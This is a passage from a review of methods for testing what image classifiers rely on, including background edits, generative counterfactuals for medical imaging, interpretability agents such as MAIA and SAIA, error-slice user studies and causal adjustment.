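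Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. ImageNet has more training photographs and finer categories, such as individual dog breeds, but neither difference explained much of it. They measured how much each network used backgrounds but did not find out what in its training was responsible.

They also made pictures of backgrounds without objects by removing a rectangle around each object. The rectangle's size still gave some information about what had been there. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds identified the missing object about 23% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. An experimenter who assumed that these pictures contained no trace of the object would overestimate how much the background reveals.

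Plain backgrounds are another option, but a large black area may itself affect the network's response. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) therefore placed cut-out objects on black, on white, and on random noise with a natural-looking mixture of coarse and fine detail. If a result holds for all three, it is less likely to depend on the choice of background.

Recent work still uses matched pairs of images. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, remove one cue, such as the water or land behind a bird, keep the rest of the picture as similar as possible, and measure the change in the score for the class the network originally chose. They discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious traces, as well as pairs in which the score fell by less than a set threshold. The threshold suits their aim of following a cue's influence through the network, but an average over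 the remaining pairs would exaggerate how much the network relies on such cues in general.

They found that the difference between the two versions is concentrated where the cue was in the early layers, then spreads to other locations. By the later layers, swapping in the cue-free signals at the original location no longer undoes the cue's effect on the answer. A saliency map drawn from one of the last layers, such as Grad-CAM's, might therefore show little heat on the water even if the water had a large effect on the answer.

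### Tools for trying out changes

The machine learning experts who advised Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, said that an experiment with altered images takes them several hours to set up. Sietzen and colleagues built Perturber, one of the tools in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample, so that users could try out a change almost instantly. It shows a three-dimensional scene, such as a dog in front of a landscape, with sliders for more than 20 factors, including the camera angle, lighting, background and texture of the dog's coat. The network's answers update as the user moves a slider.

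Because a computer draws the scene, the user can change one factor at a time. The tool can turn the dog gradually into a cat, with separate controls for shape and texture. When Sietzen and colleagues changed only the texture, a standard network switched its prediction to a cat breed, even though the animal still had the shape of a dog. Changing only the shape did not cause a switch. This crossed experiment on a single scene agrees with earlier studies that found such networks rely heavily on texture.

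Five machine learning researchers tried the tool, including two who had helped design it. Several noticed weaknesses in a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to fool it. Two saw that its answers changed a lot with the background, and three saw that they changed when the object was rotated or enlarged.

Sietzen and colleagues tested whether such observations held up elsewhere, which most papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's sample did not do. They ran a standard and an adversarially trained version of a different network on real photographs with misleading backgrounds, using a test from Xiao and colleagues. The standard network was right 22.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. To test rotation, they rendered four objects from 28 viewpoints each. The adversarially trained network's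 scores fluctuated considerably more than the standard network's for three of the four objects.

Some of the 10-point difference in the background result may have nothing to do with backgrounds, because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs too. A comparison with a control edit would have separated the effect of the background from this general loss of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues made that comparison for their own adversarially trained networks. They found that the training did not reduce the networks' dependence on backgrounds, but they did not report that it increased it.

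The tool also let people discover that they were wrong. One researcher expected blur to cause more trouble for a network trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles than for the standard network, but it didn't in the scene they tried.

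## Tests with generated images, run by experts or by AI agents

Someone using sliders like Perturber's has to think of a change before trying it. A generative model, a network trained to produce images, can generate the change instead. Researchers train it to redraw a photograph so that a classifier changes its answer, then ask people what is different. This can reveal features that nobody suspected. But people's descriptions of the difference are also beliefs formed from a picture, so they need to be tested too.

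### How a generator makes the images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, studied classifiers that look for skin cancer. They used a modified version of a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains a separate generator $G$ for each classifier $f$. The generator receives an image $x$ and a number $c$ from 0 to 9, which stands for a band of scores (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Training pushes it towards three goals:

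1. The new image should look real. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
2. The classifier's score for the new image should fall in the middle of the requested band, so that $f(G(x,c)) \approx c/10 + 0.05$.
3. The new image should still resemble the old one. If $c$ is the band of the original score and $c'$ any other band, redrawing the image for $c'$ and then for $c$ should roughly restore it: $G(G(x,c'),c) \approx x$.

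The original method gave the third goal a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that the changes would be large enough for people to see. How different two images look therefore depends partly on this weight.

They also changed the discriminator so that it compares generated images with real images of every score. In the original method, it compared them only with real images from the same band of scores, which rewards the generator for adding anything typical of that band, even if the classifier ignores it. If photographs with high boat scores often show gulls, for example, the generator might add gulls.

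For each photograph of a skin lesion, the researchers generated one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. People compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original. If the generator slightly blurs every image it produces, both versions are blurred, so nobody will mistake the blur for something the classifier uses.

### From a difference to a cause

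Suppose a generator redraws a photograph of a boat with greyer water, a hazier horizon and a slightly shorter hull, and the boat score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The changes together lowered the score, but a viewer might attribute the drop to the water alone. With Peeky and Stretchy, for example, some viewers wrongly blamed a very slight change in the background. Testing the claim about the water requires changing only the water, in this photograph and in others.

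Viewers may also overlook the change that matters. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes by editing the handwritten digits and doodles it had got wrong. People made large, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. Many programs instead look for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, which people may be unable to see. A viewer who expects a meaningful difference could easily name the wrong one. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey that found specific user tests for only about 7% of methods that generate such explanations.

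### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) contains an audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like several earlier teams, they trained networks on images from two very different sources. The images of infected patients came from a collection of 408 X-rays, most cropped from scientific publications. The other 112,120 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections was therefore a clue to the right answer.

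The main network scored 0.992 on new X-rays from the same collections but only 0.76 on X-rays from other hospitals, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a network was trained on the second set of hospitals instead, its score fell from 0.995 on that set to 0.70 on the first. Nine other network designs also did much worse on outside data. The networks had learned something that did not carry over to other hospitals, but we can't tell from these scores what it was.

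To find features that a classifier could use, the researchers trained generators to make infected patients' X-rays look like those of uninfected patients, and the reverse. The generators learned from the two collections of X-rays without using the classifiers, so their changes alone don't show which features the classifiers did use. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which can be a real sign of the disease, as well as the letters that mark the patient's left or right side and the brightness at the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably changed their answers on the redrawn X-rays. The changes were therefore enough in combination, but this test doesn't show that each of them mattered.

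The researchers then edited some X-rays by hand. The network's output is in log odds, which the table also converts to probabilities of COVID-19:

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patient's marker pasted onto an infected patient's X-ray | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Infected patient's marker pasted onto an uninfected patient's X-ray | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
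| Shoulders moved to the top corners of an uninfected patient's X-ray | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped or moved random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and fewer than 1% of these edits had as large an effect. The pattern also held in a random sample of other X-rays, so the markers and the shoulder region did influence the network. But none of the three edits pushed the probability across 50%, so other features also supported the original answers. Moving the shoulders also changes the brightness of the corners, so that edit doesn't separate the effect of the patient's position from that of the brightness of the edges.

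Data from the other hospitals help to explain why some of these clues failed there. The markers there had a different style. The direction of the X-ray beam was another possible clue. Images taken from front to back made up 40% of the American hospital's X-rays and 26% of the collection with infected patients. In the second set of hospitals, they were much more common among infected patients (58%) than among uninfected ones (5%). This would have misled a network that had learned to use the direction.

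A shortcut can also work at a new hospital. Men were infected more often than women in both datasets, so a network that relied on signs of the patient's sex would have kept some of its accuracy. Good results elsewhere therefore don't prove that a network uses signs of disease.

In a further test, the researchers cropped the X-rays to the central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better on outside data. They suspect that it switched to other shortcuts. If so, the markers influenced the first network, but removing them was not enough to fix the problem.

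### Skin lesions and two dermatologists

The skin cancer study relied more on medical experts. DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers: two from smartphone apps, two based on academic work and one modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. They trained two generators for each classifier, one on dermoscopic images, which are taken with a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and one on clinical images, which are taken with an ordinary camera.

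Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, compared pairs made from 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs. They did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version it had called malignant. For each pair, they said which lesion looked more like melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and listed the differences. They described these freely at first and later chose mostly from a list based on their own answers. These were the main findings:

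| Difference the dermatologists named | How it went with the classifiers' answers | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for one classifier on dermoscopic images | None |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | None |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | None |
| Darker surrounding skin in clinical images | More malignant | None |
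| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier | Colour shift |

The researchers tested only pinkness on its own because they could not reliably change most of the other features individually. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their dataset by various amounts and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images got more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from another, as the dermatologists' comparisons had suggested. The largest average change in score was a drop of 0.17. The test also supported their view that the pink tint came from lighting or camera settings, since they had shifted the colour of the whole image and not just the skin.

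DeGrave and colleagues say this result validates the features they identified. It does validate pinkness, and it makes the method more credible in general, but hair and brown spots still need their own tests. Colour is also unusually easy to change without affecting anything else. The researchers retrained some generators and found that the same features differed, so the findings were not an accident of one training run. But a generator that always changes two features together would pass this check too.

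The darker surrounding skin, for example, could represent a darker skin tone, a dim photograph or both, and the researchers acknowledge that their images can't separate these possibilities. A classifier that gives higher malignancy scores to people with dark skin has a different fault from one that makes mistakes in poor lighting, although either could harm the same patients. Photographs of the same person in different light would help to distinguish the two faults.

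How often the dermatologists named a feature doesn't measure how much it affects a classifier, because they will often notice an obvious change that has little effect on the score and may miss a subtle one that has a large effect. The researchers also kept a photograph only if the generators produced clean, successful pairs for all five classifiers, so the results may not hold for images that were harder to redraw. All five classifiers did poorly on a third dataset, from clinics at Stanford, but the researchers did not use that dataset to test particular features.

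### Hypotheses about eyes and chests

*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical uses of generative models, describes a study by Lang and colleagues (2024) of classifiers that predicted demographic information or medical conditions from photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, or chest X-rays. A generator called StylEx found the visual attributes that most affected each classifier and displayed them one at a time, which should make them easier to name than several changes shown together. The researchers then used these attributes to form hypotheses.

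According to the review, the method isn't designed to infer causality, and experts from several disciplines need to consider its results carefully. Experts can suggest why an attribute goes with a condition, perhaps because of a bias in who was photographed. The review mentions no further intervention or data from other hospitals that confirmed a particular attribute.

Even a list of real features may explain only part of a model's success. An abstract on Stanford's *All Publications* page describes DREAM, a technique for finding the signals in medical images that let models recognise demographic attributes. The signals the researchers identified accounted for about 15% of the models' performance in radiology and 42% in dermatology.

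### AI agents that run the experiments

The dermatologists needed about half an hour for every 20 pairs. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code and act on the results, can test hypotheses with far less human effort. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, MAIA. It used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, mostly to describe what single units in vision networks respond to.

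MAIA can retrieve the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's response to them. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, for instance, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. To keep the earlier experiments from biasing how the images are described, it can have a second copy of GPT-4V, which is given no information about those experiments, describe them.

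The researchers tested MAIA on 85 artificial units, having chosen what each one would respond to. People who compared descriptions with the right answers preferred MAIA's to Milan's in 73% of comparisons. Milan is a program that describes the photographs a unit responds to most strongly, without running experiments. People preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of human experts with the same tools in 53% of comparisons, though the experts had described only a quarter of the units.

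In another test, a network had learned to recognise four dog breeds from photographs in which each breed usually had its own background. MAIA examined 50 of the network's units and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. When the backgrounds changed, a classifier that used only these 22 units was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for a classifier that used 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. MAIA's judgements were therefore useful overall, although some may have been wrong.

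Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human supervision. It drew conclusions from small samples and was prone to confirmation bias. The image editor also sometimes failed to follow instructions. To reduce such failures, the researchers told MAIA to ask the editor to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt rather than remove it.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a test that the agent's conclusion can fail. Their agent, SAIA, works like this:

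1. It proposes a feature that a vision model may rely on and tests it by generating and editing images. For a model that detects teddy bears, it might conclude that the model favours educational settings.
2. A separate language model writes prompts for two new sets of images, one showing teddy bears in educational settings and the other showing them elsewhere. An image generator draws them.
3. The vision model scores both sets. If the first set's average is higher by more than a fixed threshold, SAIA stops.
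4. Otherwise, it looks for whatever could explain the unexpected scores and goes back to the first step. With the teddy bears, the highest scores went with a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its claim.

SAIA stops after at most ten rounds and returns the conclusion that best fits the model's behaviour. Most runs took two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each round took 10 to 20 minutes.

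The researchers built 130 test models that depend on known features of 18 kinds, including colours, materials, backgrounds and the age or sex of a person in the picture. They did this by combining an object detector with a second program that checks for the chosen feature, rather than by training models on skewed data. For example, a bird detector built to rely on beaches gives a bird its full score if the second program finds a beach and a reduced score if it doesn't. The right answer is therefore clear, but the dependence is simpler than many that a network might learn in training.

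One measure was how well an agent's description predicted which of 20 newly generated images would get high scores. SAIA's results improved over the rounds and approached those for the true descriptions. They were better than those for a Milan-style description, a MAIA-style agent, or the best of ten MAIA-style agents. SAIA has an advantage on this measure because it uses a very similar test to decide when to stop. The comparison with the best of ten is fairer, because the researchers used the same measure to pick the best agent.

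They also asked GPT-4 which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. For strong dependences, it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and there seems to be no published repeat with a 2026 model, so the scores may be a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Stopping too early

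An agent that looks for evidence in favour of its claim can miss a second cause. Suppose a detector gives high scores to benches that are wooden or on a beach. The agent suspects that wood raises the score and compares wooden benches with metal ones. If none of the metal benches is on a beach, the result matches the agent's prediction, and the agent stops without discovering that beaches matter.

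Li and colleagues tested this with ten further models. Five required two features together, and five gave a high score if either was present. The table counts how many of the two features the agents found:

| Models and agent | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features required, SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Both features required, MAIA-style agent | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Either feature enough, SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |
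| Either feature enough, MAIA-style agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |

SAIA's own test helped when both features were required, because the images meant to score low could include some with only one feature. Li and colleagues think SAIA did badly on the other five models because it stopped after finding one feature. This can explain only one of the four failures, since SAIA found neither feature in the other three. For the bench detector, it concluded that the model favoured "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often made of wood, so the agent had probably settled on something that often appears with the real cause.

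Other systems have no such test, or let the agent decide when to stop. *DEXTER* searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures with a high score for a chosen class. A language model then reads captions of the successful pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. This method needs no photographs, which is useful if the training data is secret. But the report is based only on successful pictures. An image generator prompted for a boat will probably draw water anyway, so water could appear in the report even if the classifier ignores it. To check, someone would have to generate boats on land and compare the scores.

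*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA's design, giving a MAIA agent up to 25 rounds to label a visual concept inside a model. It recommends small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time and instructs the agent to finish when it is confident. Small experiments take little compute and are easy to interpret, but an agent that becomes confident after three images may be repeating MAIA's earlier mistake of relying on small samples.

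### When the generator draws the wrong thing

All these agents depend on their image generators, which may change several things at once or fail to draw what the test requires. In one experiment on how SAIA handles such failures, Li and colleagues replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, so the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach.

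A hidden bias in the generated pictures is harder to notice when they look plausible. When asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always drew a man, so an agent studying a tie detector that relies on men might never see how it responds to a tie without a man. The researchers varied the share of men in the pictures from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the dependence every time, though it needed more rounds when most of the people were men. It did less well on models with unusual dependences, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent's language model is biased towards familiar associations and gives more weight to evidence for them.

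They also ran SAIA on two widely used models. It concluded that CLIP, which matches images with text, recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The researchers then compared real photographs with and without the features that SAIA had named:

| Object and model | Generated images, with / without the feature | Real photographs, with / without the feature |
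|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass, CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Cyclist, YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The scores differed in the predicted direction in all five cases, so the pattern isn't limited to generated images. But the difference nearly disappeared for wine glasses and became much larger for cyclists and pedestrians. People on a crosswalk may also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars, and either could raise the score. Painting over the stripes in the same photographs would be a better test of whether the crosswalk itself matters.

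## Testing a belief on newly collected or annotated photographs

Real photographs don't have the flaws that editing or generating an image can introduce, but they may differ in ways nobody controlled, as with the pedestrians on crosswalks. Comparing them is therefore a good way to test whether a model does worse on a group, but a weaker way to find out why. Johnson and colleagues measured how often people who looked at a model's errors correctly named a group on which it does worse.

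### How often people name a group that really fails

The researchers trained a network to detect objects in COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and did not plant any faults in the network. They used photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and counted an error whenever the network missed the object. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 grids of 20 photographs, with the errors outlined in red. For each grid, the students described one group of photographs on which they thought the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that belonged to it.

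Some grids contained randomly chosen errors. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, built the others by searching for clusters of similar images with many errors. Domino measures similarity with CLIP, the model that matches images with text, while PlaneSpot uses the last layer of the network being tested. Three people described each of the 60 grids, for a total of 180 descriptions.

A description counted as correct if the accuracy gap between the class and the matching photographs was more than 20 percentage points. The researchers found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the descriptions:

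| How the grid was filled | Correct descriptions | Photographs in the grid that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| All | 51% | 11.5 of 20 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated the descriptions as independent, although each person wrote 12 and three people described each grid.

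Descriptions that fitted nearly the whole grid were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. Of all the descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot grids, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because of how the algorithms choose images. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, and the network detects the broccoli in 160 of them. An algorithm that looks for similar errors could fill a grid with 20 of the 40 misses. "Broccoli on pizza" would then fit every photograph in the grid, even though the network is right on 80% of such photographs.

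People also described the same grid differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' grids, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. A team could treat the different descriptions as rival hypotheses and test them all.

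### Finding photographs that match a description

To check a description like "people feeding a giraffe", someone has to find photographs that match it, and COCO has no label for feeding. Johnson and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They turned the description into a caption and used CLIP to rank all the photographs of that class by how well they matched it.
2. They looked through the 80 best matches and kept the first 40 that really fitted. If they found fewer than 15, they dropped the description from the analysis.
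3. They computed the network's accuracy on the photographs they had kept.
4. They subtracted this from its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched a plain caption, such as "a photo of giraffe".

For the second step, the researchers wrote down rules for what counts as a match. For the giraffes, the photograph had to show at least one person, and either the person had to be holding food or the giraffe had to have food in its mouth. The researchers checked these rules against the photographs the participant had marked, to make sure they were testing what the participant meant. They sorted the photographs without knowing how the network had done on them or which algorithm had produced the grid.

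The comparison in the fourth step corrects for a bias in CLIP, which seems to prefer clear, typical views. The network found the broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs but in 88% of CLIP's 100 best matches. If the researchers had compared a group chosen by CLIP with the whole class, the easy photographs in the group could have hidden a real weakness. They also tried two other procedures, and the share of correct descriptions changed a lot:

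| Photographs of the group | Comparison | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Best matches for the description | Best matches for the class name | 51% |
| Best matches for the description | The whole class | 37% |
| Photographs that match the description better than the class name | The whole class | 68% |

The third procedure found more photographs that really matched, but they also seemed harder for the network. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network was right on 30% of the matching photographs this procedure found and 47% of those the first procedure found.

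Domino ranked first and random errors last under all three procedures, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages. Quoting the 51% as the rate at which people are right about failing groups would be misleading. The test photographs also came from the same collection as the grids, and the paper does not mention removing photographs participants had already seen. Any overlap would make descriptions look more accurate than they are, because the grids contained unusually many errors.

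### How many photographs a test needs

Fifteen photographs are few for measuring accuracy. If a network is right on a share $p$ of a group, and someone tests it on $n$ randomly chosen members, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is about 13 percentage points with 15 photographs, 8 points with 40, and 5 points with 100.

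Suppose a network is right on 60% of a class and 50% of a group within it. The gap is 10 points, so a test with a 20-point threshold should reject the claim that the network fails on this group. By chance, the test would accept the claim 15% of the time with 15 photographs and 8% of the time with 40. Mistakes in the other direction are more common. If the network is right on only 30% of the group, the gap is 30 points, but the test would miss it about 28% of the time with 15 photographs and 12% with 40. (These figures treat the accuracy on the class as known. In practice it is also an estimate, which adds some error.)

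Some of the 136 verdicts in the study are therefore probably wrong. Such mistakes affect all the algorithms, so they matter less for comparing algorithms than for checking whether one particular description is true. A company thinking of delaying a product in snowy regions should test far more than 15 snowy photographs.

### Choosing photographs without regard to the errors

A larger sample doesn't help if the person choosing it can see which photographs the model got wrong. For example, in *VISLIX* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for checking vision models, an expert wondered whether snow made a car detector worse and searched for "car in the snow weather". The expert then moved a slider until the selection included five false alarms and eight missed cars. In this selection, 38% of the detections were correct, and the detector found 27% of the cars.

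These percentages imply that the selection contained only three correctly detected cars. If a slightly different slider position had added ten more of these, the detector would have found 13 of 21 cars, or 62%. The result therefore depends on where the expert, who was looking for errors, set the slider. To avoid this, an experimenter can fix the search phrase, the rules for a match and the number of photographs in advance, and hide the model's answers until the selection is finished.

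People who want to improve a hypothesis, rather than measure accuracy, have good reason to look at the model's answers. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools respond to a hypothesis by retrieving more examples like the ones that suggested it, which may reinforce a mistaken belief. They propose retrieving counterexamples instead. If a user believes that a network misses stop signs in snow, the counterexamples would be snowy photographs in which it found the sign. If these are all close-ups, the problem may be distance, and the user can revise the hypothesis. The revised hypothesis then needs to be tested on new photographs, because the user chose the counterexamples based on the model's answers.

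### Collecting reports of failures

Developers can only find failures in the photographs they have. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021), people who use a model write failure reports, which are short descriptions of how or why they think the model went wrong. The researchers built a tool, Deblinder, to help developers make sense of many such reports.

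The main example was a network that detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. It was over 99% accurate on photographs of celebrities. Crowd workers looked at photographs it had misclassified and wrote 163 reports suggesting causes such as rimless or reflective glasses. Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map, with related words such as "frames" and "rims" close together. A developer can use the map to collect reports that seem to describe the same problem and form a hypothesis from them.

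Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why the reports don't prove such a hypothesis. The reports all concern mistakes, so the network may do just as well on most people with clear frames as on people with dark ones. The explanation may also be wrong. Perhaps the people with clear frames were also wearing their glasses low on the nose, and the network missed the glasses because of their position.

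Deblinder offers a test for each problem. To find out whether the failure is general, a developer can search the photo-sharing site Flickr for more photographs of people with clear frames, run the network on them and mark each answer as right or wrong. To test the explanation, the developer can edit a photograph, for example by darkening the frames without moving them, and see whether the answer changes. The tool keeps a running percentage for each test.

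The percentage from the Flickr search is hard to interpret on its own, because the network might do worse on Flickr photographs in general, which are less like its training data than other celebrity portraits are. The developer would therefore need to run the same search for people with dark frames and compare the two results, much as the COCO study used CLIP to choose both of its samples.

Ten people with at least three years' experience of machine learning tried Deblinder for up to an hour. Seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected that something was covering the eyes. Two named poor image quality, and two named people looking sideways. Cabrera and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that Deblinder brings out the most common patterns in the reports. This seems right, but all ten participants read the same reports, so their agreement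 doesn't show that these patterns are the real causes of the network's errors. The paper does not give the network's accuracy on each suspected group, so we can't tell how many of the hypotheses were correct.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the hypotheses were useful. The researchers collected 673 photographs of the kinds participants had named most often, such as people with clear frames or covered faces, and added them to training sets of various sizes. The resulting networks nearly always did better on test photographs than networks trained with 644 additional ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. But because the researchers added all these kinds together, the result doesn't show which hypothesis was right.

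### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Many later tools still assess groups of errors by qualities that did not predict correctness in the COCO study. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for groups with a high error rate that are "as coherent as possible", to make them easier to interpret. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), participants chose between two tools for grouping errors, partly by whether the descriptions matched the failures they expected. This criterion could favour a tool that confirms what people already believe.

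*GH-ESD* (2025) is closer to a proper test. It starts with a hypothesis, such as that a detector misses partly hidden objects, and scores every object from 0 to 1 by how well it fits that description. It then checks whether errors become more frequent as the score rises, including objects the model got right as well as those it got wrong. This uses more of the data than a simple comparison of two groups.

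There seems to be no later study in which people describe groups of errors from a newer vision model and researchers then check the descriptions on other photographs. The 2023 figures may therefore be a poor guide to how well people do with current tools.

### Why a failing group does not reveal the cause

Even a large, carefully chosen sample doesn't establish what causes a model's errors. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which is about medical images, defines an "error attribute" as one for which the model's error rate is much higher when the attribute is present than when it is absent. This definition is useful for finding failures, but the attribute may not cause them, just as dim light could be the cause of the accuracy gap for stop signs in snow.

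Suppose a network finds 80% of stop signs in bright photographs and 30% in dim ones, and snow makes no difference to it. An experimenter tests it on 100 photographs with snow and 100 without:

| | Bright | Dim | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20 photographs, 80% correct | 80 photographs, 30% correct | 40% |
| No snow | 80 photographs, 80% correct | 20 photographs, 30% correct | 70% |

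The network does 30 points worse on snowy photographs, but the gap disappears when the experimenter compares photographs of similar brightness. Collecting more photographs without matching their brightness would only make the gap more certain. Checking whether errors increase with the amount of snow might not help either, because heavier snowfall probably also makes a photograph darker.

The overall gap may be enough for a company deciding where to use the network, because the network finds fewer signs in snowy photographs like these, whatever the reason. But a company that collected bright photographs of snow to fix the problem would waste its money.

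Comparing like with like is the basic method for estimating causes from data that nobody has manipulated. In symbols, the adjusted effect of a feature is

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=1, Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=0, Z]\,\right]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output, $X$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $Z$ stands for the factors that the experimenter holds constant. One first computes the difference within each group of photographs that have the same value of $Z$, and then averages over the groups. For snow, with light as $Z$, the result is zero.

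The formula can give the same result as an experiment. For the invented classifier that uses water, holding constant whether the photograph shows a boat gives an effect of 0.35, the same as adding water to every photograph. But this only works if $Z$ accounts for every confounder and includes nothing that the feature itself influences. The data must also contain photographs with and without the feature in each group. If nobody had recorded how bright the photographs were, or if every snowy photograph had been dim, the formula could not have shown that snow had no effect.

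### Estimating causes from annotations

Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *CHIME*, applied this idea to features that people name in saliency maps. Their method works in five steps:

1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for each photograph.
2. Ask crowd workers what the highlighted parts show. They name an object or part of an object and give its colour and shape.
3. Tidy up the answers and pool them by class.
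4. Draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect.
5. Use linear regression to estimate how much each object, colour and shape affects the model's answer, with the graph determining which other factors to hold constant.

In the main version, the graph follows a template in which an object can affect the answer both directly and through its colour or shape. The method therefore holds the object constant when estimating the effect of yellow. It does not hold the colour constant when estimating the effect of a spoon, because a spoon can affect the answer through its colour.

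The researchers tested the method on two networks, Inception V3 and SqueezeNet, using photographs of three kinds of kitchen utensil and difficult natural photographs of three kinds of insect. For the utensils, they planted causes by training the networks on photographs in which each class had its own colours or shapes. Fifty-eight workers produced 565 annotations of 275 images, with one worker per image.

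The table shows the planted colours and the five strongest features that the method found for Inception V3, with their estimated effects:

| Class | Planted colours | Strongest features found |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner cutlery | Black background, bronze cutlery | Light bronze (0.74), black (0.32), knife (0.22), butter knife (0.20), brown (0.18) |
| Fish slice | Green background, silver or black fish slice | Spatula (0.48), blue (0.47), guitar keychain (0.40), gold (0.30), fish knife (0.22) |
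| Tea spoon | Yellow background, silver spoon | Teaspoon (0.62), green (0.46), yellow (0.43), spoon (0.39), bronze (0.22) |

For the cutlery, the method ranked both planted colours first. For the tea spoons, it found yellow but ranked it below green, the background colour planted for the fish slices. For the fish slices, it did not find green, and its second strongest feature was blue, which came from a few odd photographs that the researchers had added as noise. Planted shapes were harder to find, and Biswas and colleagues suggest that this is because shapes are more ambiguous to describe.

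The paper does not show how much the networks relied on the planted colours, so it is unclear how far the method caused the misses. Biswas acknowledges in a master's thesis on the same method that a network trained on biased photographs may not behave as expected. Swapping the backgrounds in some test photographs would have shown whether the network relied on green.

### What the estimates take for granted

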